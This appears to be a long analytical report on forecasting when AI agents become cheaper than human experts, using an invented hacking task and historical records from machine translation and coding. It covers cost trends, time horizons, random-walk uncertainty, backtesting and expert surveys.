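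On the logistic curve, the horizon method gives a later date than the cost trend. The forecaster can check which curve fits by testing the agent on shorter tasks of the same kind. If the agent completes half of the tasks that take people two and a half hours, the constant-risk curve is about right. If it completes half of the 40-minute tasks and few of the longer ones, the falling-risk curve fits better.

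The doubling time may not carry over from shorter tasks either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results on 228 software tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model's horizon can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, which is reassuring for a forecast that runs from 2.6 to 4.1 hours. But nobody has checked whether hacking tasks also have a range where difficulty barely rises with human time.

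Forecasters of other technologies have the same trouble choosing a model. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds that reasonable models of the cost of electrolysers, which split water to make hydrogen, give materially different projections even with the same assumed learning rate.

For the invented task, the quickest way to settle the disagreement is to test again in three months. The cost-trend method predicts that each success will cost about $5,350 by then, while the horizon method with constant risk predicts about $1,580.

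### Counting model improvement twice

Attempts are getting cheaper and success rates are rising, but multiplying the two trends counts much of the progress twice. When a developer releases a better model, a buyer can use it to get the old success rate for less money or a higher success rate for the same money. Studies of fixed-task cost measure the saving, and studies of time horizons measure the higher success rate. Including both in full would mean that the buyer gets the full saving and the full increase in success rate from the same model.

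Multiplying the trends causes the largest error when the two methods give similar dates. With the logistic curve, the horizon method gives 18 months and the cost trend gives 14, but multiplying the trends gives 8. With constant risk, multiplying shortens the wait only from 3.6 months to 2.8, because nearly all the progress comes from the horizon trend.

A forecaster using the horizon method can also include price cuts that don't come from better models. If hardware gets cheaper by a factor of 1.4 a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues used, the crossover comes after 3.4 months instead of 3.6. But newer models may cost more to run. If the model with the longer horizon costs $80 per attempt instead of $40, it needs a 6.7% success rate, and the crossover comes after 5.5 months.

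Once some model has succeeded at the task, the cleanest method is to run each new model on it and record the cost per success. This figure reflects every kind of progress without counting any of it twice.

### Technology costs as a random walk

Both methods assume smooth progress. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) describes a way to add uncertainty and tests it on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. It treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year, the logarithm changes by a fixed average amount, called the drift, plus a random shock. The typical size of the shocks is called the volatility.

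In an ordinary trend line, a year of unusually fast progress is a temporary deviation, and the cost is expected to return to the line. In a random walk, the next year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate and the forecast gets less certain the further ahead it looks. Farmer and Lafond show that the variance of the forecast error grows in proportion to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of past data. The τ comes from accumulated shocks. The τ²/m comes from not knowing the true drift, and it matters a lot for AI because the data cover so little time. With two years of data and a forecast 1.2 years ahead, it adds about 60% to the variance.

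For the invented task, a fivefold yearly fall is a drift of ln 5, or 1.61 a year. Assume a volatility of 0.8, which means that in about two-thirds of years the cost falls by a factor of between 2.2 and 11. The crossover happens when the logarithm of the cost has fallen by a = ln(6.7), or 1.90. If the random walk runs continuously, the time of the first crossing follows a standard distribution called the inverse Gaussian. With drift μ and volatility σ, its mean and standard deviation are

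mean = a/μ  standard deviation = σ√a / μ^1.5

The mean time to crossover is about 1.2 years, the same as the estimate without uncertainty, and the standard deviation is 0.5 years. The distribution has a longer tail on the late side, so the median is slightly earlier, at about 13 months. There is a 10% chance of a crossover within 7 months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 23 months.

The volatility of 0.8 is an assumption, and it may be too low. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies with faster-falling costs also have more volatile ones. Extending their two fitted curves to a fivefold yearly fall in cost gives volatilities of about 0.7 and 1.2. This goes far beyond their data, in which the fastest technology, DNA sequencing, got cheaper by a factor of only 2.3 a year, with a volatility of 0.83. At a volatility of 1.2, the 80% range for the invented task widens to between 5 and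 26 months.

Shocks also tend to persist, so a year of faster progress than expected often precedes another. When Farmer and Lafond left this persistence out of their model, it predicted mean squared errors only about half as large as those in their data. A forecaster who estimates volatility from year-to-year changes should widen the range accordingly.

Farmer and Lafond use their model to calculate the chance that one technology will be cheaper than another on a given date. The chance that it will have been cheaper at some point by that date is higher, because in a random walk the cost can fall and then rise again. In the example, the agent has a 36% chance of being cheaper than the expert a year from now and a 44% chance of having been cheaper at some point by then. The 44% figure is right if buyers can keep using the AI model that first made the agent cheaper. If providers can withdraw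 that model or raise its price, the right figure is between 36% and 44%.

This calculation covers only the uncertainty within the cost-trend method. To allow for the possibility that the horizon method is right, the forecaster can average the two methods' probabilities for each date. If the cost trend gives a 4% chance of a crossover within six months, the horizon method gives, say, 60%, and the forecaster trusts both equally, the combined chance is 32%. Averaging the two central dates instead would give a date about nine months away, which isn't especially likely under either method.

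### How errors in the inputs move the date

The table shows how much several input errors would shift each method's date. It uses the fivefold cost trend and, for the horizon method, constant risk and a 5.7-month doubling time.

| Change to the example | Months to crossover, cost trend | Months to crossover, horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1 | 3.6 |
| Success rate is 1% | 9.0 | 2.5 |
| Success rate is 0.25% | 19.3 | 4.7 |
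| Expert needs 40 hours | 9.0 | 2.1 |
| Expert needs 10 hours | 19.3 | 5.5 |
| Each failure costs $5 | 27.3 | 3.9 |
| Each failure costs $50 | Never | 5.8 |

The success rate is probably the largest source of error, because a tester sees so few successes. A rate of 0.5% might come from 2 successes in 400 attempts, which would cost $16,000 to run. The 95% range for the true rate is about 0.06% to 1.8%, so the cost-trend date could be 5 to 30 months away. With 20 successes in 4,000 attempts, the date range narrows to between 11 and 18 months, but the test costs $160,000.

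Even that range is too narrow if the attempts come from several tasks, because repeated runs on one task tend to end the same way. In METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. A standard statistical model that treats runs as independent predicted about 60%. Ten runs on each of 40 tasks therefore contain much less information than one run on each of 400 tasks. A forecaster interested in one task should run all the attempts on that task.

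Failure costs affect the two methods very differently. The cost-trend method, as used here, assumes that each attempt gets cheaper while the success rate stays at 0.5%, so the agent fails an average of 199 times for every success. If each failure costs $5 in burned accounts or lost access, failures add $995 per success, and computing can cost only $205 per success to match the expert's $1,200. Above about $6 per failure, the agent would cost more than the expert even if computing were free.

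The horizon method accounts for the cost of failures better, because a rising success rate reduces their number. Even at $500 per failure, it predicts a crossover after about 13 months, when the agent succeeds in 32% of attempts. When failures are expensive, forecasters should therefore project the success rate and apply the price trend only to the computing cost.

### Why a new model can bring a sudden jump

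The cost of a fixed task stays the same for weeks and then drops when a developer releases a model or cuts a price. If a new model came out every four months and each cut the cost by the same factor, a fivefold yearly fall would mean a 1.7-fold cut per release. The invented task would need four releases, so its crossover would come after 16 months instead of the 14 months a steady decline would give.

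Real releases improve much less evenly. On Zero Energy, AISI's hardened network, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed. A smooth curve fitted to earlier models would not have predicted this jump.

Larger, rarer steps make both very early and very late dates more likely. Suppose progress comes only in leaps that each cut the cost 6.7-fold and arrive at random, once every 14 months on average. The average trend is still a fivefold fall per year. But the chance of a crossover within six months rises from 4% in the random walk to 35%, and the chance of waiting more than two years rises from 8% to 18%.

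*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a related mathematical model in which AI improvements arrive at random and each one speeds up the next. Even an observer who knows every parameter can't predict the date exactly, and the uncertainty stays proportional to the time remaining. Li and colleagues stress that their numbers are not forecasts of AI development, but their model shows that more data would not remove all the uncertainty, because some of it comes from the timing of future discoveries.

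A trend can also change permanently. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) finds evidence that, around 2010, the cost of launching cargo into space began to fall faster with experience. A forecaster using only earlier data would have missed this. A sensible precaution for AI forecasts is to state the probability that the next release will make AI cheaper per success than human experts, based on how much past releases changed the cost of similar tasks.

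### Extrapolation against expert judgement

A forecaster could ask a panel of experts or use a forecasting platform, where many people predict the same event, instead of extending a trend. The best evidence on which approach works comes from energy, because researchers can compare decades of cost forecasts with actual costs.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked past forecasts for six energy technologies against their actual costs in 2019. Some forecasts came from structured surveys of experts, and others came from simple models that extended past trends using either time or cumulative production. The models' median forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*. The models' ranges also contained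 the true cost much more often. The experts generally gave narrower ranges, so they were overconfident.

Both groups expected costs to fall more slowly than they did. Meng and colleagues caution that results for six related technologies over at most ten years can't show that models always do better. A single change, such as a wave of government support for clean energy, could have made most of these forecasts wrong at once.

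Other expert forecasts in energy have also been too cautious:

- *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that experts surveyed in 2020 expected wind power in 2050 to cost half of what experts had predicted only five years earlier.
- *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* describes a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Actual prices reached that level in 2024.

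Complicated models can also forecast badly. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from large models of the economy and energy system that governments use to plan climate policy. On average they projected a fall of 2.6% a year, and none projected as much as 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade it fell by about 80%, compared with about 23% at the average projected rate.

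Way and colleagues blame assumptions that modellers added by hand, such as a minimum below which the cost could never fall. The cost of solar power fell below several of these minimums. Modellers have since corrected some of this, but *Are we too pessimistic?* (Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 more recent studies and found that most of their cost projections for 2050 were close to prices already on the market. Any minimum set for the cost of an AI attempt should have a specific justification, such as the price of electricity.

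Forecasting platforms have a shorter record on this kind of question. In February 2020, Metaculus, one of the best-known platforms, asked when the average price of batteries for electric vehicles and power storage would fall to $100 per kilowatt-hour. Like a cost crossover, this is the date when a falling cost reaches a set level. Before the question resolved, the median forecast from 44 forecasters was 29 June 2025, with a range from March 2024 to March 2027. It resolved in December 2024, so the median was at least six months late, though far closer than the experts' forecast of 2050. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because the Metaculus forecasters could keep updating theirs as prices fell.

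The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament whose 169 participants included experts and "superforecasters", amateurs with an unusually good forecasting record. The two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions with known answers. Both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, so forecasters aren't always too cautious.

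Expert forecasts about AI also change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date for AI that outperforms people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. But extrapolation has been unstable too. AISI's estimate of the doubling time for hacking fell from 8 months to 4.7 in one quarter.

The energy record supports extending a trend when a good one exists, but a new offensive task often has none. Farmer and Lafond also left out 13 of their 66 technologies because those showed no clear improvement, so their results don't show how often a promising trend stops. They used yearly data to test forecasts up to 20 years ahead, while most series on AI costs cover less than two years.

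The choice of trend may matter less than the length of the record. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, did best, though Farmer and Lafond describe it as roughly tied with a formula in which costs fall exponentially over time. The two give almost the same forecast while production grows exponentially, but if the growth of AI use slowed, Wright's law would predict a slower fall in cost.

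Experts are more useful for estimating the inputs to a forecast than for estimating the date itself. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts judge how complex a technology's design is and how much it needs customizing, and forecasters then use the record of similar technologies to estimate how fast its cost will fall. In tests on three energy technologies, the method's ranges overlapped with actual costs 83% to 100% of the time. For an offensive task, penetration testers could estimate how long the work takes, how many separate stages it has and what an attacker would lose if an attempt failed. The forecaster would then take the rate of progress from similar tasks that already have a record.

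### Testing the method on the past year

Before trusting a forecast, the forecaster can check how well the same method would have done a year earlier. This is called backtesting, or hindcasting. Way and colleagues report that roughly 6,000 such forecasts, covering 50 technologies and up to 20 years ahead, had errors close to the predicted size. For AI costs, the procedure could go as follows:

1. Set a cutoff date one year ago, and remove every model, price and human measurement that came later.
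2. Choose the tasks without looking at which ones AI has since completed.
3. Fit the trends to the remaining data. For each task, write down a predicted cost in a year's time, an 80% range and the probability that the crossover will have happened by then.
4. Reveal the hidden year, and calculate each task's actual cost per success with the same success criterion and token budget.
5. Score the forecasts, and compare the scores with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change.

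The backtest has to include tasks that AI still can't do. Leaving them out would hide cases where the method predicted a crossover that didn't happen, making it look better than it is. The backtest also has to use the prices and scaffolds available at the cutoff date, because an old model running in today's scaffold may succeed more often than anyone could have known then.

The Brier score is one way to score the probabilities. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if not, so lower is better. For the invented task, the random walk gives a 44% chance of a crossover within a year. It scores 0.31 if the crossover happens and 0.19 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way. The horizon method without any uncertainty implies a 100% chance, which scores 0 if the crossover happens and 1, the worst possible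 score, if it doesn't. Like the other scores that Nguyen and Fithian use, the Brier score is "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

Forecasters should score the predicted costs as well as the crossover, because whether a crossover happened doesn't show how close the cost forecast was. After a year, the cost trend predicts $1,600 per success for the invented task. If the actual cost is $800, the error in the natural logarithm is 0.69, which is unsurprising because it is less than the assumed volatility of 0.8. If the actual cost is $200, the error is 2.6 times the volatility. A few errors of that size would mean that the forecast's ranges were much too narrow.

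A hundred tasks aren't a hundred independent tests, because one unusually good model can lower the cost of all of them in the same week. Moving the cutoff back in steps of a few months gives more tests, but their forecast periods overlap. Farmer and Lafond handled the same problem by simulating thousands of artificial histories with the same overlaps to see how large the errors would be if their model were right.

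Hiding some of the tasks instead of the latest year wouldn't be enough to test a forecast. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on groups of tasks left out of the fitting, which measures how well a curve predicts a known model's success on unfamiliar tasks. Because their curves don't use release dates, the test can't measure how well anyone would have predicted the next model.

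## How forecasts for translation held up

Translation has the longest record for testing forecasts of this kind. In 1954, developers first promised machine translation within a few years, and in 1966 a US government committee compared its cost with that of human translation. Some later forecasts addressed whether machines would match human quality, but very few addressed whether they would be cheaper.

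### A promise based on 250 words

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a computer in New York that translated Russian sentences into English. Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation* describes a system with 250 dictionary entries and six rules. An operator who knew no Russian typed in the sentences. By most accounts there were more than sixty, and many were about chemistry. The rules dealt with a few known difficulties. For example, the stem *ugl* means "coal" with one ending and "angle" with another, so the program used the ending to choose the English word.

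Leon Dostert, who led the work at Georgetown, forecast when machine translation would be feasible but not what it would cost. He said computers might well be translating important kinds of text in several languages "five, perhaps three, years hence," and guessed that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words.

The forecast failed. *Language and Machines* (1966), a report by ALPAC, a committee that advised the research's government funders, describes the Georgetown project's attempt to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work. People had to correct the computer's output, and the corrected translations took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human ones.

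ALPAC also printed samples from four newer systems and noted that the 1954 translations were easier to read. The 1954 developers had picked simple sentences for their demonstration, whereas the newer systems had to translate a real article on space biology. A forecaster who took the 1954 results as a success rate would have started from nearly 100%, but that rate applied only to sentences that nobody needed translated. Hacking demonstrations can mislead in the same way when the developers choose the targets.

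### ALPAC's cost comparison

By 1964, the US Air Force was using a computer to translate about 100,000 Russian words a day, and people then corrected the output (post-editing). ALPAC could therefore compare the costs of a working service, which the table gives in dollars of the time.

| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Quality, according to ALPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the Air Force's staff | $40 | Good |
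| Machine output with post-editing | $36 | Fair |
| Outside contractors | $33 | Fair to good |
| Human translator with a computer-made glossary | About $29 (estimate) | Excellent |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $21.60 | Fair |
| Machine output without correction | $7.63 | Unsatisfactory |

Whether machine translation was cheaper depended on which human translators it was compared with. With post-editing, it cost $4 less than staff translators, $3 more than contractors and two-thirds more than the Joint Publications Research Service (JPRS). JPRS was a government agency that paid specialists to translate part-time at home. ALPAC used it as the main comparison and wondered why the Air Force was paying more for slower and worse translations.

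*Machine Translation at the Foreign Technology Division, U.S. Air Force Systems Command*, an appendix to the National Academies' ALPAC report, overstates how much cheaper JPRS was than the Air Force service. It concludes that JPRS could do the work for less than half the price, but this compares $16 per 1,000 English words with $36 per 1,000 Russian words. A Russian text becomes about 1.35 times as long in English, so JPRS charged the equivalent of $21.60 per 1,000 Russian words, as shown in the table, or 60% of the Air Force price.

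Uncorrected machine output cost about $14 less than a JPRS translation. Post-editing used up about $11 of that saving, and assembling the final copy, with its figures and equations, added about $14. The computer accounted for only $3.21 of the $36 total. Free computing would have cut the total to about $33, and free post-editing would have cut it to $25. Either way, it would still have been more than JPRS charged.

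The machine did save a little money compared with staff translators, who needed the same help with the final copy. Machine output and post-editing together cost about $19, compared with $23 for a staff translator's work. But the machine's figures leave out overheads and the cost of the equipment, which could easily have cancelled the saving.

### When correcting takes as long as translating

The National Academies' *Translation Versus Postediting of Machine Translation* describes an ALPAC experiment on post-editing. Each of 23 translators translated one passage of a Russian book and post-edited a machine translation of another. They averaged 8.7 words a minute at both tasks, so even free machine output would have saved no labour.

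The average combines very different results for fast and slow translators. The four fastest produced 34% less when post-editing than when translating, while the four slowest produced 37% more. Eight of the 23 found that they almost had to translate the original again to correct the machine's version. The percentages are rough because the groups were so small, but they suggest that the machine could pay off for an agency with slow translators and lose money for one with fast translators.

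The experiment also showed that the price of human work can change. Eleven of the 20 translators who answered the question were willing to post-edit regularly for less than their translation rate, and six of those would have accepted half the rate or less. Nearly all of them would have earned less per hour as a result. If the Air Force had paid its post-editors half as much, its cost would have fallen from $36 to about $31, making the machine cheaper than contractors without any improvement in the technology.

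Translators had little bargaining power because there were too many of them. JPRS had 4,000 under contract but used about 300 in an average month, and some worked for $6 or less per 1,000 words. Skilled attackers are scarce, so a machine that attacks networks competes with much more expensive humans than the Air Force's translation computer did.

### Passing the cost on to readers

ALPAC also considered giving readers the uncorrected output. It calculated the saving per 1,000 words as

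S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H)

Here C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is the cost of an hour of a reader's time and N is the number of readers. T_H and T_M are the hours it takes to read 1,000 words of human and machine translation. ALPAC valued readers' time at $10 an hour and assumed that machine output took 0.16 hours to read instead of 0.08, so each reader lost 80 cents' worth of time per 1,000 words. Since the machine saved $13.97 compared with JPRS, it was cheaper only with 17 or fewer readers.

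One agency made 175 copies of most of its translations. If all 175 recipients read a translation, their lost time would outweigh the saving by about $126 per 1,000 words. But people don't read everything they receive, and if only one recipient in ten read it, the two methods would cost almost the same.

The reading speed is uncertain too. Another study that ALPAC cites found that people read machine output only 21% more slowly than human translations, which would put the break-even point at roughly 65 to 85 readers. But their comprehension was 25% to 29% lower, and the formula leaves out the cost of misunderstanding. ALPAC's case against uncorrected output was therefore weaker on cost than it looked and depended more on quality.

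The most promising use of computers was to assist human translators. In a small German test, translators who had a computer-made glossary for their text made a third fewer errors than those with ordinary dictionaries, who took 66% longer on average. ALPAC estimated that this method cost $29 per 1,000 words, less than post-editing.

ALPAC itself forecast that useful machine translation was very unlikely to arrive quickly. The forecast was right, but ALPAC's report helped make it so. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, writes that the report ended substantial US funding for about twenty years. Nobody can know how fast the field would have progressed with that funding.

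Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT, told the committee that fully automatic translation would be economical once it was possible, because computers were improving rapidly, but that nobody could say when that would be. His forecast has held up better than Dostert's, but it was little use for planning because it gave no date.

### What the expert surveys asked

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine-learning researchers on when AI would reach various milestones. The abstract says they expected AI to outperform humans at translating languages by 2024. But the survey asked only when AI would translate most kinds of writing, between most widely used languages, about as well as a bilingual person with no training as a translator. The median answer from the 42 researchers who were asked this was eight years.

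The question didn't mention price, so an answer of 2024 isn't a forecast of when AI would be cheaper than a translator. It also didn't specify which texts or judges to use, and people who later graded the survey disagreed about whether AI had met the milestone. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, one person counted it as met after a few quick tests of ChatGPT. Another replied that three bilingual friends thought they were better than AI at translating web pages. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* marked the milestone as not yet reached.

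Models have improved greatly since then and have very probably passed this test. The forecast of 2024 was therefore probably about right, but we cannot tell whether it was a year early or two years late.

Small groups of experts can disagree widely about the same event. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which nine researchers estimated how many years it would take to reach an even chance of human-level translation. Their answers ranged from 1 to 200 years, with a median of 10.

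*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) repeated the 2016 question in a survey of 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The survey kept all the old milestones, so some respondents may have been predicting something AI had already done. Expected dates for the translation milestone were about 2.7 years earlier than in a 2022 survey, but the uncertainty was large enough that they might not have moved.

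Over a longer period, most of the experts' dates slipped. In the paper's 2025 journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare 18 tasks with the 2016 survey and find that the expected date had moved later for 15 of them. (The same surveys include milestones for writing code.)

### Forecasting from editing time

In December 2022, Translated, a translation company in Rome, forecast that machine translation would match the best professionals within several years (Translated, 2022). Its evidence was the time its translators take to check and correct machine output. According to The Next Web (2023), that time had fallen from about 3.5 seconds per word in 2015 to 2 seconds, and at that rate would reach 1 second in around five years, or about 2028. MultiLingual's *Research from Translated projects that MT is nearing human-like levels of performance* gives a similar date, about six years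 away.

The 1-second target is the time a professional needs to check a colleague's translation that requires no changes. Translated's *This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI* draws on more than 2 billion edits by 136,000 freelancers, a far larger sample than ALPAC's 23 translators, and measures the labour that drives the cost. ALPAC's post-editors needed almost 7 seconds per word, but they worked on paper and from Russian, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

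The company Translated sells translations and develops AI translation tools, so it benefits from the impression that the technology is improving fast. It also chose the data for the trend, which covers only English, French, German, Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, languages for which machine translation already worked well. The trend leaves out sentences that took more than 10 seconds per word, which removes some of the hardest text.

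Translated also excluded every sentence that needed no correction, which has the opposite effect. As the machine improves, more sentences drop out of the average, so the fall in measured time understates the progress. The exclusion also makes the 1-second target odd, because the average can reach it only if sentences that need correcting take no longer than sentences that don't.

The date also depends on the shape of the trend. Translated fitted a straight line, which falls by 0.2 seconds a year and would reach zero around 2033. Editing time can't reach zero as long as a person reads the text, so the decline has to slow at some point. If editing time instead falls by the same percentage each year, the same two measurements give 1 second in about 2032, four years later than the straight line does. For the end of 2026, the straight line gives about 1.2 seconds and the percentage decline about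 1.5, so an up-to-date measurement would help show which is right.

Translated explains the straight line by saying that each further improvement takes exponentially more computing and data, and that both have been growing exponentially. If so, the line will bend when that growth slows. In *The path to signularity is not linear*, Logrus Global rejects the straight-line extrapolation to 2028 and expects progress to get harder. Like Translated, it is a language company with a commercial interest in the question.

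Translation can still cost money even if the forecast comes true. An editor paid an assumed $36 an hour costs 1 cent per second, so checking 1,000 words would cost $20 at 2 seconds per word and $10 at 1 second. Buyers save more when they decide that nobody needs to check the text.

### Texts where errors are cheap

Whether to review a machine translation depends on how much harm an error does. In 2022, the company Translated counted about 50 errors per 1,000 words in machine output, 10 after a professional had reviewed it and 5 after a second review. If the first review costs $20 per 1,000 words, it removes 40 errors at 50 cents each. If the second costs $10, it removes 5 more at $2 each.

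On these figures, the cheapest choice is to publish the machine's version unchecked if an average error costs less than 50 cents, pay for one check if it costs between 50 cents and $2, and pay for two if it costs more. An error in a customer review on a shopping site probably costs the site almost nothing. In a contract, if one error in a thousand leads to a $10,000 dispute, the average error costs $10. The machine alone can therefore be the cheapest option for customer reviews years before it is for contracts, even if both use the same model at the same token price.

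As machine translation improves, going without human review gradually becomes worthwhile for texts where errors matter more. If the machine's output improves to 10 errors per 1,000 words, and two reviews at $10 each reduce that to 2, the reviews cost $2.50 per error removed. A buyer who loses $1 per error would have paid for a review in 2022 but would no longer do so.

The same differences apply to attackers. A clumsy sentence in one of a million scam emails loses the sender very little, so mass fraud could do without human translators early. A gang negotiating a ransom with one company has more to lose from a misunderstanding and may keep paying a person to check the translation. A forecast for "translation in fraud" would need a separate date for each use.

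### Translators' pay and work

Human translators have not disappeared, even though machine translation is cheap. The Standard's *AI to surpass humans in translation* quotes Vasco Pedro, the chief executive of Unbabel, which sells AI translation. Pedro predicts that people will stop doing translation work within three years, but estimates that humans still account for about 95% of the global translation industry.

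If the 95% is a share of spending, machines could still be doing nearly all the translating. Suppose machines translate 50 times as many words as people do, at a thousandth of the price per word. People would still earn about 95% of the money. A forecaster who used the industry's spending to judge whether machines had become cheaper would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

People also order more translation when it is cheaper. The company Translated expects demand for machine translation to grow at least a hundredfold and demand for professional translation at least tenfold. It also says its translators' pay has risen by 25% on average, because it pays them for the words the machine translates as well as their own. These are the company's claims about its own business, and other employers may use the same technology to cut rates. ALPAC's post-editors were willing to work for less,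 which suggests that pay can rise or fall.

A fall in human pay delays the crossover, but only slightly if the AI's cost is falling fast. If the AI's cost halves every five months, the crossover comes about seven weeks later if experts cut their rates by 20%, and five months later if they halve them. Where a person still checks the AI's work, lower pay also makes the AI's output cheaper, as it would have for the Air Force in 1964.

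## How forecasts for coding held up

The record for coding is much shorter than the one for translation, but the forecasts are more precise and researchers have measured more of the outcomes. The forecasts cover benchmark scores, the share of code that AI writes, the time programmers save, and the cost of an accepted piece of work. Only forecasts of that cost can predict a cost crossover, and hardly anyone made one. Survey respondents have estimated when machines will do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers", but those estimates give no date for any particular task. The other forecasts provide indirect evidence about the crossover. Benchmark scores show how often an agent succeeds, and productivity studies show how much work people still do when they use one.

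### Benchmark scores

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, February 2025) predicted how agents would score on three benchmarks in January 2026. SWE-Bench Verified has 500 programming problems from real Python projects, and Cybench is the public set of hacking exercises. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine learning problems, where a score of 0 matches the code the agent starts with and 1 matches human experts.

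To forecast benchmark scores, Pimpale and colleagues first fitted a straight line to the best models' ratings over time on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that converts a rating into a benchmark score. In a backtest on 38 older models, this method had a typical error of 9.5 percentage points, compared with 12.5 for a curve that predicted scores directly from release dates.

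Separate forecasts covered a simple scaffold and the best public ones because scores differed so much between them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-Bench Verified in the simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the actual scores at the end of 2025 and the median predictions of 421 people surveyed about a year earlier.

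| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, best scaffold | Median of 421 forecasters | Actual score, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 (little tuning) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The trend forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The typical error of about 12 points was somewhat larger than in the backtest, where some test periods lasted only two months. On RE-Bench, AI passed the experts' level about a year before the central forecast of December 2026, although the actual score covers only five of the seven problems.

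Cybench is the most relevant benchmark for offence, and both methods underestimated scores on it. Epoch AI suggests that the human forecasters did so because many did not extrapolate the existing trend and many expected developers to avoid publishing high hacking scores. Pimpale and colleagues expected a score of 90% in December 2026, but GPT-5.5 had already succeeded in 94% of its runs by July in the study by Kassianik and colleagues.

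Underestimating the success rate inflates a cost forecast more on harder tasks, where success rates are lower. At the same cost per attempt, forecasting a 66% success rate when the actual rate is 82% overstates the average cost per success by only 24%. The writer Benjamin Todd predicted that models would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 53% a year early. A forecast of cost per success based on the 23% would have been 2.3 times the actual figure.

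*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. For example, most forecasters expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April.

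Todd says his early forecasts were too slow because he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, but progress then followed it. Forecasters of hacking face the same choice between Lyptus Research's long-run trend and its faster recent one. Todd's experience favours the recent trend, but the coding forecasts all cover the same burst of progress, so they amount to little more than one test.

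Researchers' survey forecasts were too cautious about coding as well. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that in the late 2010s, four researchers estimated when AI would have an even chance of writing Python code. Their answers ranged from 7 to 20 years, with a median of 10, which points to the second half of the 2020s. Models were writing short Python programs several years before that. In the late-2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers gave at least an even chance that AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Today's agents can very probably do this already. Neither question covered the cost of the code.

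### The share of code that AI writes

In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) marks this prediction as missed. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18, which would put Amodei's 90% between September 2025 and September 2026. Amodei didn't specify whose code counted or how to measure AI's share of it, so the forecast is hard to score precisely.

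Even an accurate figure would be a poor guide to cost, because finishing a program takes more than writing code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads did not rise as much as releases, so the additional releases may have been less useful.

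A calculation shows how the first two figures can both be true. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest goes on deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and combining it with other people's code. If AI makes writing code 2.8 times as fast and changes nothing else, a release takes 77% as long as before, and the same team can produce 30% more releases. Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise by only 56%.

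If the team's wages stay the same, the labour cost of a given amount of coding activity falls by 64%, but the cost of a release falls by only 23%. A forecaster who measured the cost of code would therefore predict far too early a date for the crossover in finished software.

### Time saved

The best-known test of productivity forecasts is a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers from major open-source projects chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. Most tasks took an hour or two, and METR decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each.

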